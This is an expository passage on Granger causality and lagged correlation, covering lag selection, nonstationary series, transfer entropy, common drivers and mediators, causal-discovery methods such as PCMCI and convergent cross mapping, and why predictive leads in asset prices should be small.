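If a regression includes too few lags of y when predicting y, the past of x can stand in for the omitted part of y's past. For example, if y is seasonal and the regression includes three months of y but twelve of x, x may look informative even if it is only a noisy copy of y, because its twelfth lag contains last year's y. Including too few lags of the predicted series also exaggerates real effects. In the noisy-copy example, where y helps predict x, adding y reduced the error variance from 0.95 to 0.80 in a regression with one lag of x. A long history of x alone reduces it to 0.90, so about a third of the improvement credited to y was available from x's own past.

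Testing too many lags can hide a real effect. Suppose that, with 120 months of data and three lags of y, adding the first lag of x cuts the sum of squared errors from 240 to 228. Testing that lag alone gives an F of 6.1 and a p-value of about 0.015. If the analyst includes twelve lags of x and the other eleven are useless, F falls to about 1.4, which isn't significant.

*Granger Causality*, a help page for the statistics package EViews, advises using more lags rather than fewer, up to the longest time over which one series could plausibly help to predict the other. Analysts often use an information criterion instead, which penalizes each extra coefficient. With 120 observations, Akaike's criterion keeps an extra lag if it cuts the sum of squared errors by at least about 1.7%. Schwarz's stricter criterion, which Heyse and colleagues use, requires a cut of about 3.9%. Whatever the method, the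 final regression needs more lags if its errors are still autocorrelated.

The analyst should choose the number of lags without looking at the p-value for x. The study of Twitter mood and the Dow ran this test at seven lag lengths and found low p-values at only some of them.

### Series that wander

The F-test assumes stationary series. In *Vector Autoregressions and Causality*, Toda and Phillips (1993) studied how the test performs on the values of series that behave like random walks, and called their results for the unrestricted version "not encouraging". The correct threshold depends on how many separate random trends the system contains, which the analyst usually doesn't know.

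If the two series are not cointegrated, the simplest remedy is to run the test on their changes. If they are, Estima advises including the gap between their levels and testing its coefficient jointly with those on the lagged changes of x. At least one series in a cointegrated pair must Granger-cause the other, but it could be either one. Hendry and Teräsvirta (2013), in *Clive William John Granger*, credit this result to a 1986 paper by Granger.

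Often the analyst can't tell whether the series are cointegrated. Toda and Yamamoto (1995), in *Statistical inference in vector autoregressions with possibly integrated processes*, offer a way to avoid the question:

1. Find how many times each series needs differencing to become stationary. Let d be the largest of these numbers, which is usually 1 for economic series.
2. Choose the number of lags, k, in the usual way, using the values of the series and not their changes.
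3. Fit the regression with k + d lags of each series.
4. Test only the first k lags of x, and leave the extra ones out of the test.

With k = 1 and d = 1, a line of algebra shows why this works:

β₁x_{t−1} + β₂x_{t−2} = β₁Δx_{t−1} + (β₁ + β₂)x_{t−2}

The untested lag absorbs the nonstationary part of x, so the tested coefficient, β₁, now multiplies a change in x. That change is stationary, so the usual thresholds apply in large samples.

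Estima calls this procedure "simply bad statistics" because a wandering series is so autocorrelated that a real effect can easily shift to the untested lag. *Inference in Non-stationary High-Dimensional VARs* (2023), which adds the extra lag only to the candidate leading series, reports that the loss of power is minimal in practice. Judging by the algebra, the loss depends on how y responds to x. If y responds to changes in x, β₁ captures the effect and the test loses little power. If y follows the level of x, most of the useful variation is in x_{t−2}, which the test ignores. A negative result from this procedure would therefore be weak evidence against a claim that an asset price tracks the level of the money supply.

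The answer can depend on these choices. Stock and Watson (1989), in *Interpreting the Evidence on Money-Income Causality*, note that earlier researchers had used closely related tests but reached strikingly different conclusions about whether money helps forecast American output. After closely examining the trends in the data, Stock and Watson found that unexpected movements in M1, the narrow money supply, helped forecast industrial production even when the forecast also included a price index and an interest rate.

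### The same test on the chart

Prewhitening, described earlier, applies one filter to both series to preserve the delay between them. One can test whether x adds information about y by instead filtering each series with its own model. What remains of y is the part that y's past could not predict, and x helps only if its past predicts some of that remainder. In *Causality in temporal systems*, Pierce and Haugh (1977) showed that x Granger-causes y if and only if the remainders of the two series are correlated at some positive lag. Correlations at negative lags mean that y Granger-causes x.

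In the noisy-copy example, the original chart shows a correlation of 0.45 on both sides of lag zero. Passing each series through its own filter removes the apparent lead of x and reveals the real lead of y. The correlation is then zero at every positive lag, 0.23 at lag zero, and 0.17, 0.13 and 0.10 at lags −1, −2 and −3.

This chart is weak as a formal test, though. *Advertising and Aggregate Consumption* (Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee, 1980) reports an argument by the economist Christopher Sims that the correlations tend to be too small. If y helps to forecast x, a model of x that leaves out y attributes too much to x's own past, which removes part of y's effect before the correlations are calculated. In the example, the correlations at negative lags account for 6.9% of the variance of what remains of x, but adding y's past to the regression reduces the error variance by 11.1%. Estima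 reports that econometricians soon dropped the test because of its low power. The filtered chart is still useful for seeing the shape of a relation before fitting the regression.

It also depends on good filters. In a 1972 study of money and output, Sims used a fixed filter that he thought would turn most economic series roughly into white noise, and many researchers copied it without checking that it did. Belongia and Dickey tried it on 204 months of M1, wages and a price index. The filtered series scored 31, 60 and 64 on a test for white noise, well above the critical value of 7.4. Leftover autocorrelation like this can create false evidence of causality, as Bartlett's formula implies. Filtering the price index with a model fitted to it lowered its score to 5.9.

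### How much information: Geweke's measure and transfer entropy

An F-statistic grows with the length of the record, so it doesn't measure how much x helps. The statistician John Geweke proposed the logarithm of the ratio of the two error variances:

G = ln(V₀ / V₁)

G is ln(V₀/V₁), where V₀ is the error variance when y is predicted from its own past, and V₁ is the error variance after adding the past of x. G is zero if the past of x adds nothing, and it has no upper limit. In the noisy-copy example, G is zero from x to y and ln(0.897/0.798), or about 0.12, from y to x.

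In the 120-month example, G is ln(240/216), or 0.105, which corresponds to a 10% cut in the error variance. Some of that is luck, because even if x were useless, three extra lags would give an average G of about 3/120, or 0.025, on the data used to fit them.

Geweke's measure comes from linear regressions. Transfer entropy drops that restriction and asks how much the past of x reduces the *uncertainty* about y's next value. Its measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is high when many outcomes are about equally likely and low when one is nearly certain:

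T = H(y_t | past of y) − H(y_t | past of y and x)

A normal distribution with variance V has an entropy of ½ ln(2πeV). If the two series are jointly normal, the constants cancel when the entropies are subtracted, leaving T = ½ ln(V₀/V₁), which is half of Geweke's measure. *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems* (Elvira, 2026) gives the same equality.

The two measures can differ when the relation isn't linear. Suppose large moves in x, up or down, tend to come the day before large moves in a stock price, but the stock is equally likely to rise or fall. The past of x doesn't change the expected return, so G is zero, but it does change the range of likely returns, so the transfer entropy is positive. A trader could use x to judge risk, but not to choose between buying and selling.

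This generality requires more data, because transfer entropy involves estimating whole probability distributions, whereas a regression estimates only a handful of coefficients. With a short record, the estimate of transfer entropy is usually above zero even for unrelated series, so it is usually compared with the values from surrogates. Heyse and colleagues ran several methods on simulated series of 1,000 values, and only a method related to transfer entropy could detect the nonlinear links. For a few hundred monthly observations, the linear test is usually the practical choice.

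### What Granger claimed for the word

Granger claimed less than the name "Granger causality" suggests. In 1969 he based his definition entirely on predictability and warned that leaving out a relevant series can produce "spurious causality". Mises Wire's *Depends on what the word "cause" means* accuses Granger and Newbold of abusing the English language, and quotes their own remark that "temporally related" might be a better term. In 1980 Ashley and colleagues wrote that the phrase "X causes Y" needs "considerable delicacy", and that there may be no definition acceptable to everyone.

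Since the definition of Granger causality concerns forecasts, Granger thought it should be tested by forecasting data that the model had not seen. Hendry and Teräsvirta write that he was disappointed to see economists use the concept mainly to compare how well models fit the data used to estimate them.

The 1980 paper applies the method he had in mind to American advertising and consumer spending. Ashley and colleagues fitted models to the first 60 quarters of data and tested them on the last 20. After they filtered each series with its own model, the correlation was 0.50 in the same quarter and 0.18 with consumption one quarter ahead, against a band of ±0.27. Adding past consumption to the model for advertising cut the mean squared error by 26% in the test quarters. Adding past advertising to the model for consumption cut it by only 5% and made the average error worse, so they kept the hypothesis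 that advertising does not cause consumption.

They had also tried forecasting the filtered consumption series from advertising three, four and five quarters earlier. On the first 60 quarters, that model reduced the error variance by 13%. On the last 20, its mean squared error was 11% higher than that of the model without advertising.

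## From coming first to causing

One series can forecast another, even on data not used to fit the model, without affecting it. A third series may drive both, or the first may respond to what people expect the second to do. A strong cause can also leave no correlation at any lag. None of these cases involves a statistical mistake, so better data preparation and stricter tests don't remove them.

### One driver, two delays

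Suppose a series z affects x after one step and y after two:

x_t = z_{t−1} + noise
y_t = z_{t−2} + noise

Here z and the two noises are independent white noise with variance 1, so x and y each have a variance of 2. Today's x and tomorrow's y both contain yesterday's z, so their covariance is 1 and their correlation is 1/√(2 × 2), or 0.5. The correlation is zero at every other lag, so the chart has a single spike, where x leads y by one step.

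The leading series also passes the Granger test. The past of y doesn't help to forecast y, so the error variance is 2 without x. Adding the latest value of x cuts it to 1.5. With 120 observations and one lag of each series, F is typically about 39. The test finds no effect in the other direction, because the past of y doesn't help to forecast x.

But x does not appear in the equation for y, so raising x would not change y. The regression estimates that one more unit of x goes with half a unit more of y one step later, so someone who took x for a cause would wrongly expect raising x by 10 to raise y by 5.

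If the analyst also has data on z, using z_{t−2} to predict y_t lowers the error variance to 1, and adding x doesn't lower it further. z also predicts y two steps ahead, while x predicts it only one step ahead. But the regression has to include z_{t−2}. If it includes only z_{t−1}, which is unrelated to y_t, x still lowers the error variance from 2 to 1.5 and still looks like a cause.

Elvira gives the example of breathing, which influences both heart rate and blood pressure. A researcher who records only those two may find that one helps to forecast the other, even if neither affects the other, as in Elvira's simplified model.

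### When such a lead is still useful

In this example, x is useful for forecasting y as long as both delays hold and nobody acts on x. If the delay from z to x grows from one step to two, x and y move at the same time, and x no longer helps forecast y. The forecaster could not have foreseen this from the past data, which did not include z.

Acting on x can also weaken its correlation with the next y. Suppose officials start to steer x, and their decisions add independent variation with a variance of 6. The variance of x rises from 2 to 8, and its correlation with the next y falls from 0.5 to 0.25, although neither z nor y has changed.

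At a 1969 conference, the Yale economist James Tobin used a deliberately ridiculous story to criticize a proposal to control the money supply. A statistician notices that shoe sales have tracked national output closely over many years. Somebody then proposes making shoe production grow by exactly 4% a year so that output will do the same. The correlation may be real, and shoe sales may even be a useful indicator of output, but controlling them would only destroy their value as an indicator.

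### Prices that move before the event

Share prices tend to rise before the economy does. Fama (1990), in *Stock Returns, Expected Returns, and Real Activity*, found that production growth accounted for 43% of the variance of annual returns on the New York Stock Exchange. *Stock Returns and Real Activity* extended the data to 1889–1988 and found that future production growth still accounted for a large fraction of the variation. Fichtner and Joebges (2024), in *Stock Market Returns and GDP Growth*, note that earlier studies found the link between returns and growth weaker from the 1980s.

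Investors buy shares when they expect profits to grow, before the growth happens. News is the common driver here, like z in the earlier example. It moves share prices almost at once and affects output months later, through orders, hiring and investment. Similarly, a weather forecast comes before the rain and helps to predict it even for someone who knows all past rainfall, but cancelling the forecast would not prevent the rain.

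Modugno and Palazzo (2025), in *Decoding Equity Market Reactions to Macroeconomic News*, measured the news more directly. For each of 86 American economic statistics, they took the difference between the published figure and the median forecast of market participants. They combined these surprises into one index for economic activity and one for prices, giving more weight to statistics for which more Bloomberg users had set an alert. From 2003 to 2019, the two indexes accounted for up to 34% of the variation in quarterly returns on the S&P 500. After a quarter of good news about activity, companies' sales and profits rose over the next four quarters, and investment and GDP also rose.

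Share prices may still have an effect of their own. A company with a high share price can raise money more cheaply, and shareholders who feel richer may spend more. In the data, companies' financing and investment rise after good news, but they would do so whether or not share prices had any effect.

Anticipation can also reverse the expected order. If traders correctly foresee that a central bank will loosen policy, an asset's price can rise before the money supply does, even if money is the reason for the rise. A lagged correlation would then show the price leading money. Cagan (1989), in *Money-Income Causality*, accepts that asset prices can move before the events that cause the moves, but argues that such leads can't be very long, "given the sorry state of forecasting". A lead of several quarters, like the one between good news and business investment, seems possible, but a lead of several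 years would be hard to explain by anticipation.

### Money that leads income without driving it

In the 1960s the economists Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz documented that American money growth tended to turn before business activity did, and argued that money was the main force behind business cycles. Tobin (1969), in *Money and Income*, asked whether the timing supported that conclusion and built a model in which money had no effect on income. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the exchange between Tobin and Friedman in May 1970.

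In the model, banks supply whatever amount of money people want to hold, so the money supply only responds to demand. As Cagan explains it, people want more money when their incomes rise, because they make more transactions, and when their financial wealth rises. In a boom, tax revenue grows and the government borrows less. Companies borrow more to invest, but not enough to make up the difference, so financial wealth grows more slowly than usual.

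A simplified version shows how this produces a lead. Measure everything as a deviation from its trend, and let income follow a regular cycle:

income = sin(ωt)
change in wealth = −c × income, so wealth = (c/ω) cos(ωt)

Wealth falls for as long as income is above its trend, so it reaches its low point a quarter of a cycle after income peaks. Its next high point comes half a cycle later, which is a quarter of a cycle before income's next peak. Demand for money combines the income and wealth cycles, so it peaks at a time between their peaks. In a four-year cycle, money leads income by six months (an eighth of a cycle) if the two parts are equally large, and by close to a year if the wealth part is much larger.

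When a cycle repeats, an effect can appear to lead its cause. English farmers sow winter wheat around October and harvest it around August, so on a monthly chart each harvest comes ten months after one sowing and two months before the next. The harvest doesn't cause the next sowing. Departures from the usual seasonal pattern can show which causes which. An unusually large area sown one October leads to a large harvest ten months later, but an unusually large harvest need not be followed by more sowing.

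Tobin compared this with a model closer to Friedman's theory, in which money drives income. In that model, the demand for money depends on permanent income, roughly what people expect to earn over the long run. If permanent income at first moves only a third as much as current income, then when the central bank adds 1% to the money supply, current income has to rise by about 3% right away for people to want to hold the extra money. Money therefore has little or no lead over income. According to Tobin, of the two models, only the one in which money had no effect on income matched the timing that Friedman and Schwartz had reported.

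Friedman (1970), in *Comment on Tobin*, replied partly by citing other evidence that money influences business independently. According to Cagan, he also objected that the model's demand for money was peculiar, since the part that depends on wealth moves against the business cycle. Cagan adds that for most of American history the government's deficit was too small to have this effect. In the simplified version, c would then be close to zero and the lead would disappear.

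Tobin's conclusion that timing is "no evidence about causation whatsoever" is stronger than his model supports. One counterexample shows that a lead doesn't prove causation, but a lead could still make causation more likely. By Tobin's account, Friedman had answered that he knew better than to infer causes from timing. Tobin replied that readers could then treat all of Friedman's pages on timing as irrelevant detail. *Post Hoc Ergo Propter Hoc* (Hammond, 1996) calls this Friedman's most famous encounter with another economist over what the lag could prove.

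Cagan argues that most effects come after their causes and that a moderately long lead is unlikely to result from feedback, so such a lead is reasonable evidence of causation when economic theory already suggests the same direction. This is a fair argument about feedback, but it doesn't rule out a common driver, which can affect the two series after delays that differ by any amount.

### Drivers and mediators

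The Granger test can provide evidence against Tobin's particular model. In that model, money depends only on present and past income, so it can't improve a forecast of income that already uses enough of income's history. Sims's 1972 study found that US money helped to forecast output, but output did not help to forecast money. For a while this looked like strong support for Friedman.

In 1980 Sims fitted a larger model. When it included money, industrial production and wholesale prices, unexpected movements in M1 accounted for 37% of the uncertainty about production 48 months ahead. When he added an interest rate, M1's share fell to 4% and the interest rate's was 30%. Unexpected movements in the interest rate also accounted for 56% of the uncertainty about M1. Stock and Watson later found that M1 still helped to forecast production when the regression included an interest rate, so the question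 stayed open. But a lead that can shrink this much when one variable is added is weak evidence of a cause.

Interest rates could explain Sims's result either as a common driver that moves both money and production, or as a mediator, a variable that carries an effect from one series to another. In the second case, M1 affects production through interest rates, but it still loses its value as a predictor. If x affects z and z affects y, x doesn't help predict y once z is known, exactly as in the common-driver example.

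| How the series are connected | x helps to forecast y | x still helps when the regression includes z | Changing x changes y |
|---|---|---|---|
| z affects x first and y later | Yes | No | No |
| x affects z, and z affects y | Yes | No | Yes |
| x affects y directly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows give the same results in every column that uses only recorded data. The order of events can help distinguish them, because a driver moves before x and a mediator moves after it. In Sims's model, the large effect of interest rates on M1 suggests that interest rates are a driver. However, the Federal Reserve influences interest rates directly, so many economists later treated them as a better measure of its policy than M1. On that reading, Sims's result is good evidence against using M1 to measure monetary policy but little evidence that the policy is unimportant.

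If z isn't recorded, the test finds a link from x to y whether z is a driver or a mediator. Elvira illustrates the mediator case with a chain of five variables in which the second affects the fourth only through the third. With the third hidden, the Granger test finds a direct link from the second to the fourth, although the effect is real but indirect. The difference may not matter to an investor, but it should matter to a policymaker, because anything that holds the mediator fixed will stop the effect.

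### Causes that leave no trace

A thermostat makes a strong cause nearly invisible. Let y be the difference between a room's temperature and the thermostat's setting:

y_t = h_t + w_t + e_t

Here h is the heating, w is the effect of the weather and e is everything else, such as people opening doors. All are deviations from their averages, and w and e are independent white noise with variance 1. One more unit of heating makes the room one unit warmer. If the thermostat offsets the weather perfectly, h_t = −w_t, so the temperature y_t equals e_t and has no correlation with the heating at any lag. Fixing the heating at its average level would double the variance of the temperature from 1 to 2, although no test of recorded data would have linked the two.

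An imperfect thermostat is more misleading. If it offsets half of the weather's effect, then h_t = −0.5w_t and y_t = 0.5w_t + e_t, and the correlation between heating and room temperature is −0.45. Heating seems to cool the room because it runs more when the weather is cold.

Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a controller that keeps adjusting its output as long as there is any error. The output directly affects the controlled quantity, but their correlation over 1,000 simulated seconds was 0.002. An outside disturbance also directly affects that quantity, and their correlation was 0.043. Both correlations were within the range of chance. The disturbance affects the output only through the controlled quantity, yet its correlation with the output was −0.999.

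Kennaway also delayed the output's effect and found that the correlations hardly changed, even after shifting the series. This is weaker evidence about lagged correlation than it sounds, because the controller was so strong that the delay had to be shorter than about a hundredth of a second, while the disturbance took about a second to change. A correlation should appear at longer shifts, because the controlled quantity in this model is proportional to the negative of the output's rate of change. A smooth series is uncorrelated with its own rate of change at the same moment, but its correlation with its rate of change a little later can reach about 0.6 in magnitude. This would be hard to detect in practice, because the controlled quantity varied only 1/23 as much as the disturbance, and a modest error in measuring it could hide the correlation.

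Central banks try to keep the economy steady, and the better they do this, the less their actions may seem to matter. In *Granger-Causality and Stabilization Policy*, Buiter (1984) constructs economies in which the central bank's rule for adjusting money determines how much output fluctuates, yet money does not Granger-cause output.

Effects can also cancel when there is no controller. If x raises y directly and lowers it by the same amount through another series, the total effect is zero. Most methods for finding causes in data assume that this does not happen, an assumption called faithfulness. Its defenders point out that exact cancellation is extremely unlikely by chance. Kennaway answers that control systems, including living bodies, actively cancel effects, so the cancellation persists when the sizes of the effects change.

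### What a causal reading requires

To read a lagged link as a cause, an analyst has to assume at least three things about the data.

The data must include every common driver of x and y, at the right lags. This condition is the hardest to check, because no test on x and y alone can detect a missing common driver.

The series must be sampled often enough to reveal the causal links. Suppose that x affects z one day later, z affects y a day after that, and none of the three depends on its own past. Someone who samples all three every second day will find that x helps to forecast y, but will miss the links from x to z and from z to y. Kennaway gives a more extreme case, in which the current through a capacitor is exactly proportional to the rate of change of the voltage. If the voltage varies at random and the samples are further apart than its autocorrelation lasts, the current and voltage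 samples are almost independent, and no statistical method can recover the relation from them.

Controlling for a variable works well only if measurement noise is small. In the common-driver example, x is a noisy reading of z. If the analyst's record of z is noisy too, the two are like Granger's pair of noisy indicators, and x still appears to add predictive information after z is controlled for. Official estimates of money, output and prices all contain errors, so controlling for them removes only part of their influence.

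### PCMCI and hidden drivers

Researchers have developed methods that search for causal links among many series at once. A full regression is impractical for that many series. With ten series and twelve monthly lags, each regression has 120 lagged predictors, as many as there are months in ten years of data.

PCMCI, which the climate scientist Jakob Runge and colleagues developed, gets around this by choosing a few controls for each series:

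1. For each series, start with every lagged value of every series as a possible cause.
2. Remove any candidate that is independent of the series once the test accounts for other, stronger candidates. The remaining ones are the series' likely causes.
3. Test each possible link again, controlling for the likely causes of both the affected series and the candidate.

Controlling for the candidate's own causes in step 3 reduces false positives caused by autocorrelation. In the common-driver example, if z is in the data, PCMCI drops the link from x to y because x_{t−1} and y_t are independent given z_{t−2}.

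PCMCI assumes that the data include all common drivers, that faithfulness holds, and that causal links stay the same over time. It also needs an independence test that suits the data, since a linear test can miss a curved relation. The original version considers only effects that take at least one time step. A later version, PCMCI+, also looks for effects within the same step.

LPCMCI, a version for data with hidden drivers, drops the first assumption and gives less definite answers. With only x and y from the example, it can rule out that the later y causes the earlier x, but it cannot determine whether x affects y or something unseen affects both.

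Data on another series can sometimes show whether x affects y or a hidden driver, z, affects both. Suppose another series, w, affects x and has no connection with z. If x affected y, w would affect y through x, and w and y would be correlated. If w and y are independent, the link between x and y must come from a hidden driver. This reasoning assumes faithfulness, because a thermostat-like mechanism could make w and y look independent even if x affected y.

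### Convergent cross mapping

Convergent cross mapping, which George Sugihara and colleagues introduced in 2012, starts from a different idea. If x affects y, then the history of y should contain traces of x, and it should be possible to work backward from y to x. For example, if sea temperature affects sardine numbers, past temperatures should be recoverable from a record of sardines. To test whether x affects y:

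1. Describe each date by the latest few values of y.
2. For a given date, find the other dates on which y's recent history was most similar.
3. Average the values of x on those dates, giving more weight to the closest matches. This is the estimate of x.
4. Compute the correlation between the estimates and the true values of x.
5. Repeat with longer and longer stretches of data. If the correlation rises and then levels off, count it as evidence that x affects y.

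The method predicts the cause from the effect, so the direction is easy to get backward. It assumes that the series belong to one system that follows fixed rules with little randomness, so that similar recent histories mean similar underlying conditions. It also needs a record long enough for similar histories to recur. Animal populations may come close to meeting these conditions. Returns on shares and currencies are mostly unpredictable, and two similar weeks of returns may have nothing else in common. A strong common driver can also produce a false result, because two series that follow it closely can be recoverable from each other even if neither affects the other.

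### How the methods fared in 2026

Three studies from 2026 tested such methods on simulated data, where the true links were known.

*Causal Lag Structure Discovery in Confounded Time Series via Orthogonalized Adaptive Estimation* (Tan, Zanoria and colleagues, 2026) compares methods on data that include the common drivers, whose effects are nonlinear. The false discovery rate, the share of reported links that don't exist, was 4.5% for PCMCI, 12.9% for an ordinary linear regression on the past of all the series, 18.7% for VAR-LiNGAM, which assumes linear effects, and 4.7% for the paper's own method. That method uses machine learning to predict each series from the drivers, subtracts the prediction, and tests for links in what remains.

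Results were much worse when the drivers were hidden. In *LUCID*, Fesanghary (2026) simulated ten kinds of hidden driver and counted a link as correct only if the cause, the effect and the lag were all right. The F1 score, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of reported links that are real with the share of real links that the method finds. The best existing method scored 0.41. Fesanghary's method scored 0.60, as would a method that found 60% of the real links and was right about 60% of the links it reported. The comparison included LPCMCI and another method designed for hidden drivers, but this scoring may penalize methods that answer "undetermined".

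LUCID first checks whether a few hidden factors seem to affect many of the series at once, as a recession would. If so, it reduces their influence before looking for links within the same time step. This check misses a hidden driver that affects only two or three series, so the method offers little help to an analyst with just one supposed leader and one follower.

In *TCD-Arena*, the largest study, Stein, Penzel and colleagues (2026) ran ten methods about 30 million times on data that violated the methods' assumptions in 33 ways and to increasing degrees. To hide a driver, for example, they simulated an extra series that could affect the others, deleted it from the data, and raised the probability that it affected each of them. To violate faithfulness, they either adjusted two opposing effects step by step until they nearly cancelled or shrank the effects toward zero. They also added seven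 kinds of measurement error, including errors that persist and errors shared by several series.

Different methods were sensitive to violations of different assumptions, so the choice of method should depend on which assumption is most doubtful. Combining several methods could make the results more robust, mainly when the methods fail in different ways. If all of them leave out the same driver, they may all find the same false link.

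### Interventions and natural experiments

In the common-driver example, an experiment can quickly show whether x affects y, because x no longer depends on z once the experimenter chooses its value. Suppose the experimenter sets x to +2 or −2 at random for 100 steps. If each unit of x raised the next y by half a unit, the average y would be 2 higher after the +2 steps than after the −2 steps. The standard error of that difference is about 0.28, so the effect would be easy to detect. In this example x has no effect on y, so the difference would be close to zero.

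Intervention can also reveal a thermostat, even if nothing seems to change. If someone opens a window on a cold day and the room stays warm, the better conclusion is that something is compensating for the cold air, not that the cold air has no effect. Kennaway notes that in a control system, the *lack* of a response to an imposed change can be a sign of a causal connection. Turning off the heating and then opening the window would confirm that the heating was compensating.

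Economists cannot assign money supplies to countries at random. Tobin hoped, with some irony, that Friedman's followers might persuade the Federal Reserve to run an experiment by setting the money stock without regard to the state of the economy. Without one, economists have to look for natural experiments, in which something unrelated to y happens to change x.

Cagan uses an example from American banking. During the banking panic of 1929 to 1933, the money stock fell sharply and the economy collapsed. The economist Nicholas Kaldor thought the depression had caused the fall in money. In the panic of 1914, a law passed in 1908 let banks issue emergency notes. The money stock did not fall much, and no severe contraction followed. Cagan argues that, across many such episodes, sharp falls in money and business activity went together, whatever had caused the fall in money.

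The comparison is better evidence than a lead, because the law had nothing to do with business conditions in 1914. But it covers only two episodes, which differed in other ways. War had begun in Europe by then, and it soon raised demand for American goods. The emergency notes may also have helped by calming depositors rather than by keeping up the quantity of money.

Comparing the same link in several places can also help. A relation can hold in every country or period without being causal, as Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2025) show in *Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity*. If consumer confidence drives sales of two products in the same way in every region, the link between the products will be just as stable as a real effect. A promotion that changes how one product affects another in some regions will alter a real link there but leave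 the false one unchanged. The paper's method looks for such changes without needing data on where the promotions took place. With ten regions, it is guaranteed to find the affected ones only if the promotion changes the link in at least one and at most four, the change is large enough to detect, and the hidden driver works the same way everywhere.

For asset prices, the most practical natural experiments are surprises in scheduled announcements. The date is fixed in advance, and subtracting the forecast removes most of what traders had already anticipated. Modugno and Palazzo used this design with daily data and found that the S&P 500 tended to rise on days when news about economic activity was better than forecasters expected. The design works well for reactions within hours or a day. Over twelve weeks, dozens of other announcements also move the price, so a slow effect of money on Bitcoin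 would be much harder to isolate, even if the change in the money supply was unexpected.

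## How large a lead in prices can be

If traders know that one series moves before a price does, they can buy or sell ahead of the move, and their trading makes the price move sooner. Economists therefore expect lagged correlations with returns to be small, whatever the leading series is. The same reasoning gives a rough limit above which a correlation is implausible.

### Why a known lead should disappear

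Suppose a share trades at 100 and will be worth either 110 or 90 in a month, with equal odds. A public indicator released today predicts the outcome correctly 70% of the time. If traders ignore it, the price stays at 100 until the end of the month, and the indicator has a correlation of 0.4 with the month's price change.

If traders use the indicator, a good reading immediately lifts the price to 0.7 × 110 + 0.3 × 90 = 104, and a bad one lowers it to 96. After a good reading, the price then rises by 6 with 70% probability or falls by 14 with 30% probability, so the average change is zero, as it is after a bad reading. The lagged correlation is now zero because the indicator's whole effect on the price comes on the day of its release, although the indicator is as informative about the share's value as before.

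In *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly* (1965), the economist Paul Samuelson proved more generally that if prices are correct forecasts, their next change is uncorrelated with earlier changes. The same reasoning applies to any other public series, because if something known today could predict tomorrow's change in a forecast, today's forecast would not be the best available.

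*Efficient Capital Markets* (Fama, 1970) calls a market efficient if its prices fully reflect all available information. Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize* explains that competition makes markets efficient, because traders who see a favorable signal keep buying until the price reflects it.

So a cause can move a price with no observable lag. If a central bank's announcement moves a currency by 2% within a minute, daily data show both on the same date. The lack of a lead in daily or monthly data is therefore weak evidence against a cause. The argument applies only to leads that traders know about, so a lead that nobody has noticed could last for years.

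### Why some leads can survive

Some returns can be predictable even in a competitive market, because they pay investors for bearing risk. Econlib's *Efficient Capital Markets* notes that efficient-market theory allows prices to be expected to rise, since risk-averse investors would not otherwise hold shares. Sims (1980), in *Martingale-Like Behavior of Prices*, states that competitive asset prices need not be martingales, which are series whose expected next value equals the current one.

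If the reward for risk changes over time, a series that tracks it will predict returns. Dividend yield, the ratio of dividends to price, may be an example. *Predicting returns with financial ratios* (Lewellen, 2004) gives two explanations of why a high yield might come before high returns. Shares may be too cheap and later recover, or investors may be demanding a higher return. Both imply a positive lagged correlation, so we can't tell from the correlation which is right. The difference matters to an investor because in the second case the extra return comes with a risk that other people accept lower returns to avoid.

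The other reply is that somebody has to gather the information. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) models traders who can pay a cost c to learn part of an asset's future return. The others try to infer it from the price, but random changes in the asset's supply also move the price. If the price revealed all the information, nobody would pay for it, but then the price would reveal nothing and someone could profit by paying. The market settles where paying and not paying are equally attractive, and the price then reflects only some of the information.

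Their equations give the size of what is missing. The share of the variance of the informed traders' information that the price fails to reflect is

(e^(2ac) − 1)/n

Here a measures how much traders dislike risk, and n is the variance of the part of the return that they can pay to learn, divided by the variance of the rest. With n = 1 and ac = 0.01, about 2% of the information is missing from the price. If the information costs ten times as much, about 22% is missing. More noise in supply does not change this share, because enough additional traders buy the information to offset the noise.

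Grossman and Stiglitz proved this only for one kind of investor and normally distributed returns, but it is plausible in general that cheaper information should leave less profit. Money supply figures are free to download, so the cost of information gives little reason to expect them to have a lasting lead, unless working out what they imply is expensive.

### What a correlation is worth

Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, provide a way to turn the size of a correlation into money. They split an asset's return above the riskless rate into a constant average, a part that a signal predicts, and a shock. An investor who weighs expected return against variance holds more of the asset when the predicted return is high. Without the signal, this investor's average excess return is S²/γ, where S is the asset's Sharpe ratio and γ measures the investor's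 dislike of risk. With the signal, it is

(1/γ) × (S² + R²)/(1 − R²)

The investor does as well as if the asset's Sharpe ratio had risen from S to S*, where

S*² = (S² + R²)/(1 − R²)

With one predictor, R² is the square of the lagged correlation. S and R² must refer to the same period, so a yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.4 must be converted to a monthly one. The squared ratio is proportional to the length of the period, so the monthly S² is 0.16/12, or 0.0133. If the monthly correlation is 0.1, R² is 0.01 and S*² is 0.0233/0.99, or 0.0236. Multiplying by 12 and taking the square root gives a yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.53.

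The last two columns of the table show how many months of data an analyst needs to detect each correlation.

| Monthly lagged correlation | R² | Yearly Sharpe ratio, starting from 0.4 | Average excess return, as a multiple | Months needed to detect it | In years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25% | 0.44 | 1.2 | 3,136 | 261 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.53 | 1.8 | 784 | 65 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 0.82 | 4.2 | 196 | 16 |
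| 0.3 | 9% | 1.17 | 8.5 | 87 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 2.05 | 26 | 31 | 2.6 |

(S* averages over months with large and small positions. The strategy's own record would have a somewhat lower ratio because the size of the position varies. For a correlation of 0.5, it would be about 1.6.)

A strategy with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.6 would beat the riskless rate in about 94% of years, compared with 66% for the market, whose ratio is 0.4. If a free public series made such a strategy possible, large investors would use it until it stopped working. Campbell and Thompson write that regressions with a large R² would be "too profitable to believe" and that investors should suspect they are spurious.

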